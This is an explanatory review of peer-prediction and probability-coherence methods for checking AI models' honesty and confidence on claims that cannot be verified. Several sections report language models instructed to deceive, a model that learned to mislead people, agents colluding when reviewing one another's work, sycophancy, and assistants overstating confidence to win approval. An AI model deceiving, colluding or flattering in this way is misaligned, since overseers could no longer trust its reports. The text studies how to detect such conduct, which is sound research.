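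A scorer who doesn't know the reviewers' prior beliefs can't rule out that they have all colluded to swap labels, saying "favourable" when they mean "unfavourable" and the reverse, because the swapped reports contain the same information as honest ones. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, proved that such a scorer can't always make honesty score strictly higher than swapping. They designed a method under which honesty scores as high as swapping and higher than any other strategy that everyone might share. Swapping takes extreme coordination, so a more realistic worry is that reviewers will all give the same answer regardless of what they think.

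In the truth serum, a group in which everyone gives and predicts the same answer scores zero. An honest group also averages zero if α is 1, because its members' scores then always sum to zero. With a smaller α, an honest group outscores the group that gives a constant answer, though only by about 0.04 per person in the reviewer example with α at 0.5.

Asking many questions stops reviewers from gaining by always giving the same answer, but they can still gain by basing their answers on a shared superficial cue. Suppose half the claims come with an impressive graph, and every reviewer says "favourable" exactly when she sees one. The reviewers always agree on the same claim and agree half the time on different ones, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme gives them 0.5 points on average, compared with 0.08 for honest judgment.

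Honesty may also not be the best strategy when starting beliefs differ. Suppose the scorer assumes that half of all claims are true, but a reviewer thinks 80% are. After an unfavourable impression, she still expects her honest peer to report "favourable" with probability 66%. The scorer would predict 71% if she reported "favourable" and 54% if she reported "unfavourable". Since 71% is closer to her own estimate, she expects a score of −0.65 from lying and −0.67 from honesty. Miller and colleagues suggest asking reviewers for their starting beliefs before they see the product. With the truth serum, a scorer can use the reports to check whether respondents share a starting belief, but Lehmann knows of no study that has done so. He notes that starting beliefs often differ widely in public datasets.

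Extra knowledge about the peer can cause a similar problem. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a review panel who can also guess what computer scientists will think of a proposal. If the scorer asks only for her own opinion, she may change her answer so that it better predicts a computer scientist's report. They recommend asking separately for her own opinion and her guess about the computer scientists' opinion.

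### Evidence from people

In his review, Lehmann found only sparse and weak evidence that these methods make people more honest. He does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business, mainly because most are too complex to explain. An incentive can't work if respondents don't understand how their answers affect their pay.

When people understand the payments, they may find a strategy that pays more than honesty. In 2014, Gao and other researchers had online workers play a simple peer prediction game many times and showed them the possible earnings. The workers soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more, while a group on fixed pay was more honest. But repetition made coordination easy, and honesty took no effort in this game, so fixed pay would probably do worse on tasks that require research.

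In most tests of the truth serum, researchers tell respondents that honest answers will maximise their reward but don't explain the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to donate real money gave 44% of their earnings. People who were only asked what they would donate said 77%, but this fell to 47% when the researchers told them that honesty would increase their reward.

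The statement works less well in other studies. Barrage and Lee had students vote on donating to public goods. On average, 40% voted to donate when the vote was real, 81% when it was hypothetical, and 66% when it was hypothetical with the truth serum. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of survey methods, describes a study in which the truth serum eliminated the bias for only one of the goods tested.

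Lehmann concludes that the intimidation method reliably improves accuracy. This is evidence that people respond to being told that honesty maximises their rewards, not that the formula makes them honest. What they are told may also be false, since it holds only if everyone else is honest and the method's other assumptions are true. In at least one study, honest respondents did not maximise their rewards.

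A third experiment by Weaver and Prelec is a better test of the formula, because they made no claim to participants about honesty. Participants said which names they recognised, including some invented ones, and saw their truth serum scores after each answer. They claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on. This suggests that people can learn from the scores alone, but Frank and colleagues found that adding such feedback to the intimidation method made little difference.

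Simpler methods have had mixed results. Choice-matching pairs an unverifiable question with a checkable one, such as energy from fusion in 2100 with a fusion milestone in 2030. Part of each person's reward depends on how well people who gave the same answer to the unverifiable question did on the checkable one. This encourages honesty if people think that those who share their view on the first question will also do best on the second. In a Warsaw study, researchers paired support for solar panels with donations for reforestation. Only 54% of participants expected the two to rise together, and 25% expected the opposite, so for many participants the method didn't reward honesty.

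The most encouraging result comes from Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, who tested a method called peer betting and fully explained the payments to participants. Participants had to identify the correct one of two boxes, and could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from it. Those who bet on other people's answers did more of this work than those on fixed pay, but less than those who bet on the truth. More work led to more accurate answers. But in another study, a very similar method, the Bayesian market, had no effect on honesty.

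### What the theory promises about honesty

The theorems show only that honesty is an assistant's best strategy if it wants to maximise its expected score, the method's assumptions hold and the other respondents are honest. In the basic example, an assistant that expects its peers to praise every claim would maximise its expected score by doing the same.

An assistant may also want something besides a high score, such as a user's approval. In the basic example, an honest unfavourable report earns 0.07 points more on average than a false favourable one. If the assistant values the approval from a favourable report at 0.1 points, it does better by lying. Miller and colleagues propose multiplying the scores to overcome such conflicts of interest. Doubling them would raise the advantage of honesty to 0.14 points, enough to make it the better choice. The scorer therefore has to know roughly how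 much the assistant stands to gain from lying, and no multiplier helps if the assistant doesn't care about the score.

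## Peer prediction tried on language models

People often don't understand how peer prediction pays them. A language model doesn't need to understand the payments, because a developer can use them as training rewards. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tried peer prediction on models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters.

### Using one answer to predict another

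In their method, a source and a target answer the same question. A third model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's exact answer is, once without the source's answer and once with it. The source scores

log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer).

Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 20% without reading the source's answer and 50% after reading it. The source then scores ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. If the source's answer instead lowers the probability to 10%, the source scores ln(0.1/0.2), or −0.69. Each participant serves as the source for every other participant, and its final score combines the results.

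The expert's prompt contains three earlier questions with answers from two students, Alice and Bob, then a new question with Alice's answer. The software records the probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer. The expert never judges whether an answer is right. The answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so the scores depended mostly on the reasoning rather than the final answer.

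Qiu and colleagues proved that if all participants and experts share a starting belief, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. They also proved that starting beliefs can differ, as long as they come from the same population and don't differ too widely. With enough participants and experts, nobody can then expect to gain more than a small amount by lying.

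The number of participants and experts needed can be large. Suppose that one participant's answer never changes the probability of another's by more than a factor of 2.7, and that starting beliefs differ by no more than that factor. For a four-option question, the formula then requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of experts to be 95% sure that nobody gains more than 0.1 points by lying. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert.

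### Results with a small expert

The experiments used 37,079 questions with known answers in 85 domains. Qiu and colleagues used those answers only to check the results. They first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then scored answers from four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, using a 135-million-parameter model as the expert. Training the deceptive model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones recovered most of the lost accuracy. Having a model grade the answers directly worked less well, even when the grader was about 50 times larger than the expert. However, three of the four copies were honest, so a reward for resembling the majority might also have worked.

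Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate honest copies of a model from deceptive ones. The scores did this better when the participants were larger relative to the expert, including when they were more than 100 times its size. Direct grading did worse than guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times the grader's size. The same pattern appeared when the participants came from different developers, and with a model that had learned to mislead people from ordinary training on human feedback.

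The scores tracked accuracy well only in some subjects. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.66 across science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but it was 0.33 elsewhere, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. These correlations use each model's average score in each domain, so they don't show how well a score identifies a correct answer.

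For individual answers, the score's correlation with correctness peaked at 0.19, with a half-billion-parameter expert. It was −0.04 with a three-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a seven-billion-parameter one, while direct grading by a seven-billion-parameter model reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a right-or-wrong label. That comparison explains little, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of about 0.8. It also can't explain the negative correlations.

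### Why weaker experts might do better

Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A juror who can work out the answer learns little from the informant, but one who can't must rely on the testimony, so an honest informant helps a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of damage. The scoring formula partly supports this account. The source can gain at most ln(1/0.9), or 0.11, if the expert already gives the target's answer a 90% probability, but up to 2.30 if the expert gives it 10%.

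If this account is right, detection should improve with larger participants and worsen with a larger expert. The study's results in the table show how often the honest copy of a model outscored the deceptive copy, where guessing would give 50%. All the models are from the Qwen 2.5 family except the smallest expert, SmolLM.

| Expert's parameters | 0.5B participants | 1.5B participants | 3B participants | 7B participants |
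|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36B | 71% | 66% | 80% | 79% |
| 0.5B | 67% | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| 1.5B | 69% | 73% | 75% | 77% |
| 3B | 50% | 62% | 54% | 44% |
| 7B | 75% | 81% | 75% | 74% |

With the three smallest experts, detection generally improves as the participants get larger, as the account predicts. But detection doesn't steadily worsen as the expert gets larger. On 7B participants, the 3B expert did worse than guessing, while the 7B expert was right 74% of the time. With two more participant models included, the 7B Qwen expert had the best average of the six experts tested (74%), while a Mistral expert of the same size averaged 62%. The choice of expert clearly affects detection, but an expert's size doesn't reliably predict how well it will do. Larger participants may also be easier to sort for a reason unrelated to the expert, such as more fully following the instruction to deceive.

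The account also predicts that a strong expert will produce scores near zero, but the scores favoured wrong answers. Shared mistakes could explain this. If a strong expert gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and a correct source raises it to 90%, the source scores only 0.12. But if the source and target make the same mistake, the source's answer might raise the probability of the target's wrong answer from 5% to 50%, for a score of 2.30. In the experiment with negative correlations, three of the four participants were smaller than the 7B expert and may often have made mistakes to which it gave a low probability.

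Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best one. This is sensible for similar questions, but a tester couldn't check whether the chosen expert still performs well on open research claims.

### When deceivers are no longer a minority

Deceivers can also outscore honest models when there are enough of them. With four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and a Mistral 7B expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, the honest copies still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

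With the smaller expert, each participant still scored higher on average by being honest, provided the others' answers stayed the same. Participants can therefore have an incentive to be honest even when ranking them by score would sometimes put the deceivers first. The theorems cover a participant that lies alone, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee against groups that lie together.

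Language models can collude without being told to deceive. In *PROVE* (2026), agents that reviewed one another's work colluded in 65% of test sequences. Further training cut this to 1% by teaching them to withhold approval when the required evidence was missing. The training reward relied on records that a program could check. An open research claim may have no such record to show whether an approval was justified.

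### Judges that score one another

In the peer elicitation games that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025, one model answers a question and three others judge whether the answer is correct, without a separate expert. Each judge's score is calculated from the product of two answer tables. Over ten rounds, the software raises the probability of verdicts that would increase a judge's score, without retraining the judge. The majority verdict then determines the final answer.

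On MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, the majority was right 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the best competing method. On a set of difficult school science questions, the figures were 87% and 78%. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions with four options each, they were 23% and 18%, both below the 25% expected from guessing.

These tests measure accuracy, because none of the judges had a reason to lie. They also don't satisfy an important assumption of the proof, that the judges' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Chen and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the judges run separately, but the models can still have learned the same mistakes. One judge was the same Qwen model that had written the answers, and another was a DeepSeek model built on Qwen.

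### Training against flattery

A developer can also use repeated answers from a single model as the group of respondents. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* did this to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to agree with the user. For each true-or-false question, the model read the user's opinion and produced 64 separate responses. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of what percentage of people would say "true". The training reward for each response was its Bayesian truth serum score.

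Suppose 60% of the responses side with the user, but the group predicted that 70% would. Siding with the user earns an information score of ln(0.6/0.7), or −0.15, while disagreeing earns ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29. Training therefore makes disagreement more common.

Before training, the three-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 changed its answer on 23% of test questions when the user stated an opinion. After training, it did so on 4%, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Rewarding correct answers directly gave a similar result, although the truth serum needed no correct answers. Of four other models, only Phi-3 clearly improved on this test, and the researchers used the correct answers to choose which version of it to keep. Their automatic rule had picked a version that was unaffected by the user's opinion only because it gave the same answer to every question.

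The theory doesn't fully explain why the training worked. Training on the prediction score alone, which doesn't depend on the model's answer, reduced answer changes by 14 percentage points, compared with 19 for the full reward. Witkowski and Parkes' version of the truth serum has a stronger guarantee for small groups, but it did not significantly reduce answer changes. Each training setup was run only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

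Reducing flattery makes a model's answers more honest if the user's opinion had pulled them away from the model's own view, but that view may still be wrong. If a model firmly believes something false, all 64 responses will tend to repeat it, and the reward will preserve the error. The truth serum also gives a group that always states the opposite of its beliefs the same reward as an honest group, so the method relies on starting with a mostly honest model.

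### Knowing what others will get wrong

In slides for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, Qiu and colleagues describe a simpler way to find the stronger of two reasoners. They ask how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The obvious answer is three, but the correct one is four. (The problem appeared in the SAT, an American college admissions test, in 1982, and its author got it wrong.)

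Someone who knows that the answer to a question is four can guess that most people will say three, while someone who believes it is three will probably expect everyone else to agree. The test therefore ranks Alice above Bob if she predicts his answer and he fails to predict hers. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer.

However, Alice would also pass if she answered five and predicted that Bob would say three, so the test can show that she knows her view is unusual, but not that it is right. A dishonest reasoner could also predict others carefully and then answer at random, so that nobody could predict its answer. The method with a separate expert prevents this by scoring the answer itself.

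That method still doesn't reward information that only one participant has, because such information doesn't help predict anyone else's answer. This is a serious problem for research, where an assistant may be the only one to notice an important result. Qiu and colleagues suggest using large, varied groups to address both this problem and collusion, but call these remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

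The surprisingly popular rule also needs some respondents to know the truth and anticipate the majority's mistake. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of such an informed minority among five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. Across four sets of yes-or-no questions, neither this rule nor voting reliably beat a single answer. The models were much better at predicting one another's votes than at recognising when their own answers were right.

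### Models that make the same mistakes

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also gave models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models agreed well above chance, by up to 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The measure corrects for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared tendency to pick one letter can't explain this. Peer prediction would reward such answers as informative.

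Models share mistakes on real questions too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with two Claude models on graduate-level science. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 67% to 71% of the time, compared with 31% to 38% expected by chance. The models were usually confident in these shared errors, though each comparison had only 14 or 15 questions that both models got wrong.

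Such correlations make adding more models much less useful. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models' errors on rough numerical estimates. At that correlation, 30 estimates provide only as much information as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.59), or about 1.7, independent ones. Errors were not noticeably more correlated within model families than between them, so choosing models from different developers may not help much.

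Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found a more useful way to choose models, based on how differently they organise their writing. They compared 703 pairs of models on ten benchmarks and scored how often each pair gave the same wrong answer, with 0 meaning no more often than chance and 1 the maximum. The average score was about 0.14. It fell from 0.167 for pairs whose writing was organised most similarly to 0.086 for those whose writing was organised most differently. The chance baseline allows for wrong options that most models tend to pick, so these scores leave out some of the shared error that would distort peer prediction.

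Some reported correlations between models' errors are weaker evidence of shared beliefs than they appear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models. Each error is a forecast minus the outcome, so the shared outcome alone makes the errors correlate. If half the events happened, two forecasters who gave independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points would have an error correlation of about 0.86. On multiple-choice tests, answering habits can also look like shared beliefs. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in 24 models' errors was a preference for certain answer letters, mostly due to one small model.

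Agreement between models can still be useful. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), it was the best way to choose among 12 candidate answers on several reasoning benchmarks without knowing the correct one. Agreement helped because the models' errors were less correlated than a single model's. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (2026), apparently a later version of the work by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, suggests treating agreement as a warning that a question needs checking, not as proof that the answer is true.

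### What a high score shows about honesty and confidence

When most participants are honest and know the subject, a lone liar usually lowers its own peer prediction score. Scoring lower than other copies of the same model is therefore some evidence of deception. A high score is weaker evidence of honesty, because models can also predict one another through shared mistakes, habits or collusion.

The score is even less informative about stated confidence. The probabilities in Qiu and colleagues' formula are the expert's estimates of what another model will write, not the assistant's confidence in its own claim. Suppose an assistant is 70% confident that a model recognises safety tests, but tells the user it is 90% confident. Its explanation would be about equally useful for predicting a peer's explanation whichever number it stated, and the false number would be only a few characters in a long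 answer.

A tester could instead ask for confidence ranges and score those, as Miller and colleagues proposed. But if the assistant and its peers are all overconfident, each one's inflated report will help predict the others'. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that the models' stated confidence tracked agreement nearly as closely as it tracked correctness.

All the questions in these experiments also had known answers. Honest models tend to agree on such questions because they have learned the same facts, so a lie stands out. On open research questions, honest models may disagree, or agree only because they were trained on the same speculation. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues came closest to testing such questions by including 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training cutoffs. The surprisingly popular rule and every voting method did no better than chance on these,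 though larger models with search tools might do better.

Researchers could test peer prediction on something closer to an open question by creating a question whose answer only they know. They could train a model to behave oddly for a reason they choose, then ask several assistants to investigate and explain the behaviour. They would instruct some assistants to exaggerate their confidence, and others to agree on a false explanation and give it. If peer prediction scores still identified the honest assistants, and distinguished an honest 70% from an exaggerated 90%, that would be much better evidence that the scores could do the same on a real research claim.

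## Coherence of probabilities across related questions

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. A tester can check this without knowing any outcome, even though they can't check a single probability for an unresolved claim. For example, if an assistant gives a 70% chance that a model recognises safety tests, it should give a 30% chance that the model doesn't.

### How incoherent probabilities guarantee a loss

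Suppose exactly one of two rival explanations is right, and an assistant gives each a 60% chance. Treat each probability as the price at which the assistant would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if that explanation is right. A bettor can sell the assistant both tickets for $1.20. Only one ticket pays out, so the assistant loses $0.20 whichever explanation is right. If the assistant had given each a 40% chance, the bettor could have bought both tickets for $0.80 and collected $1.

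Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities for a finite set of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book exists against them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) uses this theorem to measure how incoherent a model's forecasts are. The guaranteed loss only measures how badly the forecasts conflict, so the model doesn't have to bet or care about money.

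### The main checks

The six most common checks each compare a few related probabilities. The last column gives reports that would fail.

| Check | Rule | Reports that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 70% that a model recognises tests, 45% that it doesn't |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A reworded) | 70% that a model "recognises tests", 55% that it "can tell tests from ordinary use" |
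| Implication | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 40% that a method helps on every benchmark, 30% that it helps on the maths benchmark |
| Conjunction | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 60% that a result replicates in mice, 50% in rats, 55% in both |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 50% that a drug proves safe, 40% that it works if it is safe, 35% that it is safe and works |
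| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 70% for a theory now, 60% if an experiment succeeds, 40% if it fails |

Under the expected evidence rule, the assistant's confidence today must equal the average of the confidence it would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. The last row breaks this rule because no weighted average of 60% and 40% can equal 70%.

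The paraphrase check is the most basic of the six. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which tests language model agents for Dutch books, calls it a precondition for coherence that different descriptions of the same event get the same probability. If an assistant's probability depends on the wording, it is attached to a description rather than an event, and the laws of probability apply only to events.

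### Generating related questions

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed consistency checks for systems whose answers people can no longer judge. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human, and found that it can still contradict itself. Rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning, but in rare cases it greatly changed the engine's estimate.

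They also asked GPT-4 for forecasts, which by their measure strongly violated the negation rule on 11% of questions and Bayes' rule on 59%. Bayes' rule links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. GPT-4 and the models in the larger study that followed are no longer current.

For *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) collected yes-or-no questions from forecasting platforms and news articles, and used GPT-4o to write related ones. For example, one original question asked whether the United States would pass a certain artificial intelligence (AI) law before 2028, and another asked whether Canada would adopt a national AI policy. The combined question asked whether both would happen.

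Random combinations of questions would often be absurd, so Paleka and colleagues had a language model rate how relevant the questions in each of 2,000 combinations were to each other, and kept the top 200 for each check. They also used a model to reject sets that lacked the intended logical relation. Each forecaster then answered every question separately, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The forecasters included versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1.

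### The arbitrage measure

Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage measure is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee in a market where prices move as the bettor trades. If prices were fixed, the bettor could repeat a winning set of bets forever. A bettor who moves a claim's price from p to p′ earns ln(p′/p) if the claim is true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false.

For the negation check, let a be the assistant's probability for a claim and b its probability for the negation. The bettor moves the claim's price to p and the negation's price to 1 − p. The total profit is 2 ln p − ln a − ln(1 − b) if the claim is true, and 2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a) − ln b if it is false. The guaranteed profit is largest when these are equal, which makes it

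−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Suppose the assistant gives the claim 50% and its negation 60%. The second report implies 40% for the claim, and the bettor's best price is about 45%. The guaranteed profit is −2 ln(√0.2 + √0.3), or about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure, a threshold that allows for small random differences between answers. The two 60% reports in the ticket example give a profit of 0.04.

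The logarithms make the measure stricter near certainty. Reports of 89% for a claim and 1% for its negation also sum to ten percentage points away from 100%, but their measure is 0.057. The first report implies an 11% chance that the claim is false and the second implies a 1% chance, a large disagreement for anyone who has to plan for the claim being false.

Even OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs based on platform questions.

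### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's arbitrage measure with its Brier score on the original questions, whose answers were known by then. A positive correlation means that forecasters who contradicted themselves more were also less accurate.

| Check | Correlation on platform questions | Correlation on news questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
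| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

General ability explains part of this, because better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the platform questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The conditional check correlated more strongly. But the comparison covered at most 14 forecasters, and the best of ten checks will look good partly by luck. A related check with three linked claims also had high correlations on both sets of questions (0.78 and 0.75), so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

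The conditional check may be more useful because it is harder to pass without knowledge. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence checks. It also passes the implication and conjunction checks. It fails the conditional check because 50% × 50% is 25%, but it would report 50% for the conjunction.

Andrews and Sarkar tested many related probabilities together, which can reveal conflicts that are missed when only a few are checked at a time. They gave 15 models 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate conversations, for the probabilities of 14 events the next day. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance that the return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it, and 81.67% for the two ranges combined, although the first two add up to 78.33%. If each probability were the price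 of a ticket that pays 1 when the event happens, a bettor who bought a third of a ticket on each range and sold a third of a ticket on the combined range would gain about 0.011 whatever the return.

A computer can find the most profitable set of bets for a total stake of one ticket. The reports can be made coherent without changing any probability by more than this profit, but no smaller limit would work. For the two 60% reports, the profit is 0.10, because the assistant could fix the conflict by lowering both to 50%. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making Mistral's reports coherent would have required changing at least one of the 14 probabilities by about 20 percentage points on average.

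The models' rankings by coherence and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91, although the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Adding a news headline about the company to the prompt made the reports less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold. A tester comparing two assistants therefore needs to use the same questions and wording for both.

### Questions about 2028

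Coherence checks are most useful for questions that nobody can answer yet. Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028 and turned them into 3,000 sets, 300 for each check. The questions included whether Australia's economy would grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years and whether Switzerland would hold a referendum on joining the European Union.

Paleka and colleagues tested only a version of GPT-4o, which failed the negation check on 49% of the pairs, the conditional check on 66% of the sets and the implication check on 7%. These figures measure its contradictions in 2024, and its accuracy on the questions will be known only later. A developer could train a model to pass these particular checks, so they suggest keeping part of any future question set secret. A model that only read the questions during training would gain less than on an ordinary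 test, because there are no answers to memorise.

### Forcing probabilities to fit together

If incoherent forecasters tend to be less accurate, repairing their forecasts might make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates a related question, gets GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for both questions, and replaces the original forecast with the bettor's best price. Repairing negation pairs reduced their average arbitrage measure from 0.036 to 0.012. But the Brier score on the original questions worsened from 0.185 to 0.204, and violations of the conditional check increased. A repair based on expected evidence improved the Brier score to 0.172.

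The repair can make a forecast worse. Suppose an assistant gives a claim 80%, which is the right probability, but misreads the negation and gives it 50%. The repair moves the claim to 67% and the negation to 33%. Whether or not the claim is true, the two reports' combined logarithmic score improves by 0.105, the profit the bettor could guarantee. But all the expected improvement comes from the bad report. The expected Brier score on the claim worsens from 0.16 to about 0.18, because the repair adjusts both reports without information about which was wrong.

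Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used the reasoning behind each forecast to make related forecasts more coherent. They had GPT-5.1, with a search tool, answer ForecastBench questions and several related ones. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and reasoning together and revise the probabilities. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the measures of incoherence fell by 83% to 90%.

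Coherence alone added little accuracy. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set removed all the measured contradictions but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. An untrained language model that reconciled the forecasts also removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. When Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning from their trained model, its improvement shrank to 2.7%. The reasoning helped the model judge which forecast to trust, and the model's training also rewarded accuracy on questions with known outcomes.

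*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training models directly to reduce the losses a bettor could guarantee by betting against their probabilities. A developer who did this would need to vary the checks and measure accuracy separately. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the negation rule fell from 11% to 3%, but violations of Bayes' rule rose from 59% to 69%.

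### Near-certainty can hide contradictions

An assistant that is almost certain of everything passes some checks easily. If it gives 100% to each of two claims and to their conjunction, it satisfies the conditional rule, since 1 × 1 = 1. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, found that near-certainty can make a model look more coherent than it is.

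Matta and colleagues used two-step questions, such as where the director of a certain film was born. An easier version of each question supplies the first answer, here the director's name. Anyone who can answer the full question should be at least as confident about the easier one. They measured the confidence of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways. They asked it for a probability, measured how strongly it favoured "true" over "false" when judging its own answer, and sampled 16 answers to each question to find the share that agreed.

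The model's stated confidence was lower on the easier version only 4.9% of the time, mainly because it was close to 100% on both versions. When confidence was measured by agreement between answers, it was lower on the easier version 31% of the time. But the model's stated confidences in several different answers to the same factual question, which should have added up to 100%, missed that total by about 500 percentage points on average, because the model was nearly certain of each answer.

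The 31% probably overstates how incoherent the model's beliefs are. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born, and the easier version names the director, Jones. If the model wrongly believes that Smith directed the film, and knows where Smith was born, it may be 90% confident in its answer to the full question but only 40% confident in its answer to the easier one, because it knows little about Jones. That drop is coherent, since the easier version corrected a false belief. Sampling also adds noise. If the model's true rate of agreement were 70% on both versions and each were sampled 16 times, the easier one would score lower more than 40% of the time by chance. Matta and colleagues also acknowledge that the share of matching answers may not measure belief at all.

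Checks for agreement have a similar weakness, because an assistant that ignores what it is judging will always agree with itself. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten ways of measuring confidence on 11 models. Most gave similar numbers when the prompt or answer was reworded without changing its meaning, but also when the model gave an answer with a different meaning. A tester should therefore pair each paraphrase with a claim that means something different. An assistant that gives 70% to an explanation, to a rewording of it and to its main rival has passed the paraphrase check only because it didn't distinguish between the explanations.

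### Whether new evidence moves confidence far enough

Coherence also governs how confidence should change when evidence arrives. A claim's odds are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the earlier maths example, the result was 80% likely if the explanation was correct and 30% likely otherwise, so it raised confidence from 70% to 86%.

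Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether models revise their probabilities as the theorem requires, using the probabilities that models assign to words. In one example, they measured how much the statement "I prefer reading social observers" raised the probability that the speaker's favourite author was Jane Austen rather than William Shakespeare. They also measured how likely the model thought a fan of each author was to make that statement. Under Bayes' theorem, those two likelihoods determine how large the change should be.

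The correlation between the expected and actual changes ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and was generally higher for larger models. But every model's changes were too small, typically 30% to 48% of the required size on the study's logarithmic scale. In the maths example, an assistant that moved half as far as it should on that scale would rise from 70% to 79% instead of 86%. The correlation doesn't measure this shortfall, since a model that always moved half as far as required would still have a correlation of 1. The models had no more than about 15 billion parameters and hadn't been trained as assistants, so the results may not apply to current assistants.

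Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) found in *From Evidence to Belief* that models followed the Bayesian expectation well when given true evidence, but departed from Bayesian principles with other types of evidence.

A tester can also check whether a model's confidence changes in a predictable direction as it reasons. It should not, because the starting confidence should already account for any predictable change. *Martingale Score* (2025) therefore compares the confidence a model expresses at the start of its reasoning with its confidence at the end. Suppose claims that start at 70% end at 80% on average, and those that start at 30% end at 20%. The starting confidence then predicts the direction of the change, so the model is reinforcing its initial answer instead of weighing evidence.

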